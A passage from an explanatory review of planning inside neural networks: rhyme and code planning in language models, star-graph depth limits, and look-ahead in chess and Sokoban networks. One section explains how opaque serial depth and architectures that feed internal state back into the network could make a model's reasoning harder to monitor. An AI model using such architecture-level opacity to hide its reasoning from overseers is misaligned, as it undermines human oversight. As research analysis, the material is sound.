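The intermediate "say an" features matter. A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. But when the researchers boosted the planning features again and held all the other features fixed, so that only direct effects could get through, most of the benefit disappeared.

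One could also object that "an accountant" is in effect a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen answer with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next word should be "is" because the number after it is 1. Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Larger models wrote "is", and their planning features influenced that choice.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, added a control using a similar question about seven keys, four of them lost. They changed the activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B at the question mark to push it towards the answer "1". The model then wrote "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt instead, it never answered "1", so the intervention must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. This was one of the questions on which the intervention worked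 best, and on most of the others the number rarely changed.

These abilities are patchy. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features when Qwen-3 had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and changing those few had little effect. They suspect that a model learns to prepare for a word case by case, where doing so reduces training error enough, rather than acquiring one general ability to plan.

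### Three studies of rhyme in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude, because its internal activity isn't public. In 2026 three groups studied rhyme in openly available models instead, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They collected first lines for ten rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and computed a steering vector for each change of rhyme:

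v = 1.5 × (mean activity for "-ight" lines − mean activity for "-ing" lines)

They took both averages at the same layer and the same position near the end of the first line. When the model read a new first line ending in "-ing", they added v to its activity at that position only, then let it write the second line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the original rhyme appeared without steering.

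Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to finish what was left. Even someone who had never seen the first line would probably complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light." All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters, the smallest they tested.

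Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines and reached a more negative conclusion. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

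The researchers tested for backward planning by comparing two versions of the second line without its last word, one written normally and one written under steering. If the steered words prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily after them. But when the researchers steered it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme equally often after either version. Without steering, it usually went back to the original rhyme, even after the steered words.

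In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with interventions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. At the line break, probes could detect the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and the signal was stronger in larger models. In ordinary prose, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing common words.

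For the causal test they used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activity from one line into the other, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the model's second line took the copied rhyme. When they replaced the activity in all layers at once, they obtained these results, each from 100 attempts:

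| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The last word controlled the rhyme in the model's early layers, and the line break took over around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information from one position to another. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probe could decode the rhyme at the line break, but the models made almost no use of it there. This shows that a model may not use information that a probe can decode.

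### How far the studies disagree

The choice of intervention explains little of the conflict, since Ma and Rui got the same pattern when they repeated their main comparison with steering vectors like Maar's. The two studies largely agree on where the models hold information about the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found that steering worked at the last word in every model, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2.

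They disagree about what those facts mean. Changing the activity at "fright" so that it resembles "fear" is a lot like editing the prompt. A model that improvised its second line and used the rhyme only at the end would respond the same way as one that had planned. Getting the second line to end in a rhyme for "fear" is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself. For this reason, Ma and Rui look for a separate representation at the line break, but their test can miss planning. A model might use the last word of the first line throughout the second without copying anything to the line break. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so their results don't address backward planning.

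The results on backward planning conflict mostly because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and asked whether the remaining words favoured the rhyme at all. Two or three well-chosen words, such as "in a golden", are enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where its own rhyme could compete, and asked whether the steered words did better than the original ones. This test is harder, and a model that prepares for the rhyme only a little, at the end of the line, could easily fail it.

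Both groups also traced how the rhyme reaches the second line, and their findings are consistent. Qwen-3 14B begins the line with little planning. Near its end, certain features make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme forward. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near its end. So in most of these models the rhyme probably shapes the last few words rather than the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also saw traces of such short-range planning in features that led Qwen-3 to write "in the night" as a unit. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, steering with features of this kind produced a coherent sentence that led up to the chosen word in only about 10% of cases.

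The open models also seem to plan less specifically than Claude did. Claude's features stood for particular words, whereas most of Qwen-3's rhyme features stood for sounds. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light", they changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that choosing a specific word in advance may emerge in larger models.

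### Planning in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found a different explanation for the carrot couplet in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had prepared for "habit". Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion came together only at the last word. But their definition of planning requires a feature for a specific future token, so it would not count preparation for a sound.

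They mainly studied short Python programs. To count as planning, a feature had to promote a token that the model would write later. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later one, and remove the later one from the program. Of 60 problems that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36 fell into neither group, for example because the future token was already in the prompt or because suppressing a feature produced nonsense.

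In one of the planned cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. Features for that "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing those features made the model close the bracket instead, so it never wrote the rule, and its program failed the problem's tests.

Another problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model used the standard formula:

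n × (n + 1) × (n + 2) ÷ 6

Features for the "2" were active before the model wrote the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different program, which called itself repeatedly and gave wrong answers. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, also had features for the "2", but it had features for a minus sign from an incorrect formula as well. It followed the incorrect plan. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula.

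That earlier version solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues infer that training a model to follow instructions improves its choice between plans but doesn't create its ability to plan. This conclusion is tentative, since there were only 24 problems and all were chosen because the later version had solved them.

### Candidates without a visible search

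Claude had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at the same time. Explicit search also generates several possibilities, but it then has to evaluate them, for instance by working out what sort of line each would allow. Lindsey and colleagues reported no such step. Learned associations could explain the result, with the sound suggesting both words and the carrot favouring one of them, so on the present evidence this is amortized planning.

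When the researchers changed the model's target, it composed new lines ending in "habit" and "green", so it wasn't simply recalling a finished couplet. The tetrahedral program is more ambiguous because its formula is in many textbooks, and a model that had recalled the whole formula would also have the "2" ready before the first bracket. Nainani and colleagues' criteria can't distinguish a plan the model worked out from a template it retrieved.

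Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked more systematically for signs that models keep several options open. They compressed the network's activity at different points into a small set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. The measure is mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing A doesn't help predict B, and it increases as A becomes more informative about B. In path-finding tasks with several correct answers, the activity before the answer contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't go on to write. This information extended further ahead when the task required it and stayed close to the next token when only local grammar mattered.

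This method avoids a common problem with probes, which can learn patterns that the network doesn't use. But mutual information is still a correlation. It is the same in both directions and can't show that the model compared the alternatives or that they affected its choice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

### One line of verse

All of these plans are short. "Rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break, and in Ma and Rui's couplets the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the break. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning more than one token ahead was rare even in Qwen-3 14B. Mistakes also matter less in a line of verse than in a block puzzle, where one wrong move can make the next one illegal. Many different words can lead to the same rhyme, and an awkward phrase doesn't make the ending impossible.

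The models were also modest. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, the open models had at most 72 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen switched off Qwen-3's written reasoning for the couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that later training with reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than ordinary training does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

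## Path-finding without written steps: how far ahead one forward pass can look

Claude represented "rabbit" internally seven words before writing it, but choosing the word probably took only a few associations between sounds and meanings. Planning becomes harder when each step depends on the result of the one before. Researchers measure how many dependent steps a model can complete in one forward pass by giving it path-finding puzzles to answer without writing anything first.

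### A puzzle with one difficult move

A graph consists of points (nodes) and the lines between them (edges). In a star graph, several branches of equal length leave one central node. The model must name the first node on the way from the centre to a target at the end of one branch. Here the centre is 7 and the target is 9:

```
      12 ── 4 ── 31
     /
    7 ── 25 ── 18 ── 9
     \
      3 ── 40 ── 16
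```

The model doesn't see this drawing. It reads a list of edges in random order, with random numbers as names:

```
18 9, 7 3, 4 31, 25 18, 40 16, 7 12, 12 4, 7 25, 3 40
```

The answer is 25. A model that looks only at the three nodes near the centre (12, 25 and 3) will be right a third of the time, because each node has two neighbours, their branches are equally long, and their numbers are unrelated to the answer.

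Starting from the target, 9, is easier. It appears in only one edge, "18 9", so the path must pass through 18. The other edge with an 18 is "25 18", and 25 is next to the centre. Each lookup is simple, but it needs the result of the previous one. A solver could also follow all three branches outward at once to see which reaches 9, but that takes just as many steps and requires keeping track of every branch.

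### Why next-token training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this task to show the danger they saw in next-token training. Their models had to write the whole path, starting from the centre. They trained small networks from scratch, and GPT-2 large, on up to 200,000 graphs of the same shape, until the models made no mistakes on the training graphs. On new graphs of that shape, the models did no better than guessing, choosing the right branch out of five about a fifth of the time.

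The models had learned a shortcut. Given the correct node 25 during training, a model can look up the edge to find 18, and then do the same to find 9. It can predict every node except the first without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. When they gave the trained models a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

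That leaves only the first node to provide a training signal for planning, and the signal is weak. Suppose the right procedure is a chain of five lookups, and the network could learn any of ten operations at each step. There are then 100,000 possible procedures. A procedure with four of the five lookups correct still gives wrong answers, so the training signal doesn't indicate that it is close.

The same kinds of network learned the task easily when they wrote the path in reverse, from the target back to the centre. They could evidently do the individual lookups, but they hadn't learned in training to chain them internally.

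### Success with a mixture of easy and hard graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer network on more varied graphs with up to 41 nodes. The network had to predict only the next node, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. They also controlled each graph's "lookahead", roughly the number of steps a solver must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

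In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and a network trained on these graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5. The researchers then split the training examples equally among all lookaheads up to 20. After training on 883 million of these examples, the network solved new graphs almost perfectly.

To find out how, they changed parts of the network's attention and input and traced the effects. For every node, the network kept a record of which other nodes it could reach. Each layer merged these records. If the record for 7 contains 25, and the record for 25 contains 18, the next layer can add 18 to the record for 7. Because whole records merge, the reach can double with every layer:

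reach after n layers ≤ 2ⁿ steps

Six layers could therefore cover up to 64 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a hand-built network in which each added layer also doubles the distance over which the network can check for the target.

This is a form of search, since the network computes where every branch leads before it picks one. The search was less powerful than the formula allows. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Training became less likely to succeed as the graphs grew, and making the network bigger didn't help.

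### The depth ceiling

One study had found complete failure and the other near-perfect search at 20 steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) attributes the difference to what the networks had to discover. A network trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs can learn a short version of the procedure first and then extend it. Xu and colleagues removed this help by training each model on star graphs of a single length, with only the first node as the answer.

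They began with branches of three nodes, which they count as three steps. (With two nodes, the answer is simply the target's neighbour.) Whenever a model succeeded, they went back to the untrained version and tried branches one node longer. They used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and adjusted the scores for guessing:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. The table shows for how many of the five branch counts each model beat guessing:

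| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen-3 8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen-3 32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Models thousands of times larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, could look at most two steps further ahead. Size helped more with the number of branches, since the small transformer couldn't handle ten. Nearly all the results were either close to perfect or close to guessing. Oddly, Qwen-3 32B learned five-step graphs with four or five branches but not with two or three, which suggests that whether a model learns the procedure in training depends partly on luck.

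Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they put three solved examples in its prompt and switched off its written reasoning. It beat guessing on graphs of up to seven steps and failed at eight. Its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. Without the examples, it managed five steps.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models that had learned five-step graphs could solve longer ones without further training. Qwen-3 32B stayed above chance up to eight steps. The study's summary gives eight as the overall limit, although one passage implies nine for GPT-4o. Yet the same models never did better than guessing when the researchers trained them directly on six-step graphs.

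So a model can execute a strategy at lengths where it could not have discovered that strategy. In training, the small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives chance accuracy. Then it either discovered the strategy and quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, or began to memorise the training graphs. The larger models went through the same two stages.

The models' mistakes suggest that they worked backward from the target. On graphs longer than those it had trained on, Qwen-2.5 7B usually named a node on the correct branch but too far from the centre, and these answers made up 95% of its errors. It seems to have followed the right path back from the target but stopped too early.

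In the small transformer, attention also moved from the target towards the centre over successive layers. Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on this activity, so their evidence is weaker than Saparov's. If the models do work backward, they are planning without explicit search, because only one path leads back from the target.

### Why written steps remove the limit

In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path from the target back to the first node. For the example above, the model would write "9 18 25". All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates, even for graphs of 20 steps, the longest tested. Their average skill at that length was at least 0.99.

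Within a forward pass, results can only move from lower layers to higher ones. If the network finds at layer 40 that the path goes through 18, layer 5 can't use that result, even if the network does its lookups there. Once the model writes "18", the next forward pass takes it as input at the bottom layer and can use the whole network again. If the number of layers limits one pass to s dependent steps, a model that writes t tokens can complete up to about s × t.

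Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument precise. They break a network into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the operations in the longest chain that must run in sequence between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, that chain has at most 11,662 operations. Even adding up a few thousand numbers takes about a dozen operations in sequence. If widely believed conjectures hold, some planning problems with uncertain outcomes need chains that grow quickly with the size of the problem, so a network of fixed depth can't solve large cases in one pass.

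In the control, however, the written steps gave the models more forward passes and also showed them every correct intermediate node during training. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write its steps and then gradually removed them. It could then solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass, up from three steps before. Its eight layers had therefore always been enough for six steps, and versions with 16 or 32 layers had failed at four steps, as the original had. For short paths, then, the written steps helped mainly by teaching the procedure. Extra passes become essential when a problem needs more steps than the model's layers can carry out in one pass.

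Written steps aren't always enough. Saparov and colleagues trained small networks to explore graphs step by step, including deciding when to turn back, but they still had trouble with larger graphs. Tracing the path backward through a star graph never requires that decision.

### How far the result generalises

"Seven steps" means that GPT-5.4 did better than chance at that length, not that it was reliable. A model passed at a given length if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of the five branch counts. At six steps with ten branches, GPT-5.4 chose correctly about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

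There is also little evidence on the larger models. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs of each kind, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer, so more data might have helped it look further ahead. GPT-5.4 was not trained on the task. For the models that Xu and colleagues could train, prompting with examples never let them look further ahead than training did, so GPT-5.4's true limit may be higher than seven. There seem to be no published star-graph results for newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

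It is unclear whether real training resembles these experiments. The discovery ceiling appears when every training problem has the same length. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of most problems, which is closer to the mixture that worked for Saparov and colleagues, so a large model might learn much deeper strategies for familiar kinds of problem. But making long problems as common as short ones was important to their success, and nobody balances ordinary text that way.

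Star graphs are also unusual in offering no clues about which branch leads to the goal. Someone looking for a kitchen can usually tell which door is more promising, and in other problems such clues let a model choose well without looking far ahead. But the path back from the goal has no forks, so following it for seven steps isn't equivalent to planning seven moves in a block puzzle, where each move opens several possibilities.

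Results from mathematics support the same conclusion. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested how often reasoning models had the answer before they wrote any reasoning. On school-level word problems, this happened about 20% of the time in languages such as French and Chinese. On problems from a hard American competition, the models rarely had the right answer early and depended on long written reasoning. The school-level problems are well known, so some of the early answers could come from memory, and 20% may overstate how often the models calculated the answer before writing.

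### Architectures that reason internally for longer

These limits apply to networks that must turn their results into text before they can use their lower layers again. Several newer designs skip the conversion to text by feeding internal activity back into the network.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, built a model that pauses before some tokens and runs its internal state through the network several times. They trained these extra states to predict the tokens that would follow. This raised the share of full-size Sudoku puzzles the model solved from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of blank tokens to an ordinary model made no difference on these puzzles, so the gain didn't come just from having more positions to compute on. The method helped much less on mazes (21.5% with it, compared with 18.5% without).

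A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) tested one with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics. It came within one percentage point of a model that wrote out its reasoning, and its thinking phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. But it performed worse unless training matched its internal states to the written steps of correct solutions. This fits Xu's finding that models can carry out internal strategies they have trouble discovering.

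How much these designs extend the hidden part of a calculation varies enormously. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest hidden chain of a standard transformer as roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the text. Doubling the width adds only four operations per layer, while running all the layers twice doubles the total. Among open reasoning models the figure has grown slowly and never exceeds 17,000. A model that feeds its internal state back at every token multiplies it by the number of tokens, potentially many thousands. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design of this sort.

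The length of a model's hidden chain can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a rough draft of a block of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that its hidden chain is 28.6 times as long as that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times as long if they can.

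How far ahead one forward pass can look became a practical concern in September 2026, when reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra used a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

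Even a threefold increase would be small compared with what feeding back the internal state at every token allows. It also wouldn't necessarily produce longer hidden plans, since the small transformer stopped at three steps with either 8 or 32 layers. A deeper network would have more layers in which to execute a plan, but training would still have to find the strategy.

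## Chess and Sokoban networks: what search inside a network looks like

Training sometimes produces a network that looks several moves ahead. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play games. These networks take in a board and output a move, and they were trained without text, so they are not language models. Researchers study them because games have exact rules and a definite goal. People have also written search programs for chess and similar games for decades, so researchers know what parts a search has and can check whether a network contains them.

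### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that program. The network alone chooses a move in one forward pass, and it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, like most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The 64 squares of the board take the place of tokens, so researchers can examine the network's activity square by square.

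Many chess positions need no look-ahead, because a rule of thumb gives a good move. To find harder ones, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Without the rook move, White would be giving away a knight. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

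They first ran a causal intervention. They changed one detail of the board, such as by removing a piece, and chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. If Leela looks ahead to the rook move, replacing the activity at h4 should affect its choice of move, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

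It mattered a great deal. They measured the effect in log odds:

log odds = log (p ÷ (1 − p))

At layer 10, copying the activity of the third move's landing square lowered the log odds Leela gives to the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter. Of the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

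Next they traced how this information reaches the decision. One attention head often carries it from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way one type of piece moves, including 22 for knights and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Leela apparently uses such heads to compute what a piece could do after it arrives.

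A probe could predict the third move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in the kind of puzzle Jenner and colleagues selected. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The tests also followed only the best line of play, so they don't show whether Leela compares that line with others, as a search would.

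### Longer sequences and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that on longer puzzles Leela's activity contained information about the fifth and even the seventh move. The signal for the seventh was weak, and Cruz thinks it is close to the network's limit. The head that carries information back from the third move also seems to carry it back from the fifth. This head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when checkmate was near.

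To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about 50%. When Cruz disturbed the network's activity at the square where the third move of one line lands, Leela often became more likely to choose the other first move. So the consequences of both lines can influence the choice, which is closer to search than following one line.

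Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence is also incomplete for the opponent's replies, which a chess search would need to consider. Probes can detect those replies, but in both studies, disturbing the squares where they land had little effect when the player's own moves landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

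### Finding the right move and playing another

Look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

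The cause seems to be a learned preference for safety. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela's late layers increasingly favour quieter moves. When the researchers changed activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the position after the correct move and to the position after the move Leela ranked first. It rated the correct move higher in 97% of cases, so a search program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. The network evidently doesn't make that comparison reliably in a single pass. With the external search program switched back on and enough time, the full engine recovered the lost solutions.

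### Why strong play doesn't reveal the method

Ruoss and colleagues presented their grandmaster-level chess network, which has 270 million parameters, as amortized planning. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles without explicit search. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, solved 95.6% with a search program.

But "without explicit search" describes only the software around the network, not what happens inside its 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. Among smaller versions with equal numbers of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 solved 81.3%. The improvement is consistent with internal search, but extra layers could equally help a network apply more complicated rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela in design and strength,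 so it may look ahead as well.

A network can also find a move that seems to require a long plan without looking ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela team's account of a newer design, includes a position from a famous game in which Nigel Short marched his king across the board, and the team's network finds the same idea. A human player would have to see where the march leads, but a network could find it by giving each king move a high score as the position arises.

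Changing the game is a more revealing test, because a search program can handle a chess variant once it has the new rules, whereas learned rules of thumb may no longer apply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained to imitate chess moves that made legal moves even in very unfamiliar positions. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and to Horde, which gives one side a mass of pawns. But against people on Lichess, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess. Its rules of thumb evidently transfer quite far, so even success on a variant is limited evidence of search.

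Adding a search program still helps these networks, whatever they compute internally. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, a Leela network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with a search program.

### A box-pushing agent that plays better after a pause

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a single wrong move can make the level impossible to solve.

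Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban without giving it a description of the rules or a search program. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps some of its internal activity from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before every move. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels, each with four boxes. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about five percentage points when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move.

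Waiting would not help Leela's network, which starts afresh with each position. The Sokoban agent can continue an unfinished computation while it stands still.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and examined how the extra time helps. The agent could solve some levels only after pausing for six steps. Without the pause, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the others. With more time, it developed a longer plan before making a move it couldn't undo.

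The agent also learned to create such pauses itself. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level, although every step reduced its reward. The accuracy of its internal plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers had it wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

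### Plans that form, change and steer the agent

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They questioned whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out because of how it worked inside. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wanted evidence from inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

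Researchers trained probes on a Sokoban-playing network to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time, and became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation. In some levels, a longer route replaced one that ran into an obstacle, or the agent changed which box it would push to which target.

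Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes guide the agent by building 200 levels with a short and a long walk to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added activity that meant "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels, depending on the layer they changed. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

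The evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them is therefore good. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it rests on selected examples of routes changing. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found plans, and could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no separate estimate of how good each plan was, and the agent didn't need more thinking time on levels that required more work from A*, a standard search method. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search.

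### How the agent extends a route

A year later Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights directly. Its memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, laid out like the board. They identified 59 as path channels, which store planned movements. Most of these stand for one direction, and activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. Suppose a box must go down twice and then right twice to reach a target, T:

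```
↓  ·  ·
↓  ·  ·
→  →  T
```

The "down" channels are active on the first two squares of the route and the "right" channels on the next two. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

The network builds a route in stages:

1. It activates short segments next to boxes and targets.
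2. Learned weights extend each segment, passing activity to the square where a box would be after a move, or backward to the square it would have come from. Other weights add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative.
4. If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger activity suppresses the weaker.

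Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right, the other right then down. Both routes were active at first, but soon only one was. After the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

This mechanism helps explain why the 2024 study found no score for each plan. The agent prefers short routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner, so it doesn't need to calculate and compare their lengths. The strength of the activity works somewhat like an estimate of value, but it doesn't reflect the penalty for each extra step. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks. Guided by their account, they also made the weights that extend routes 40% stronger, and the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, then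 solved a 40×40 level.

### The parts of a search

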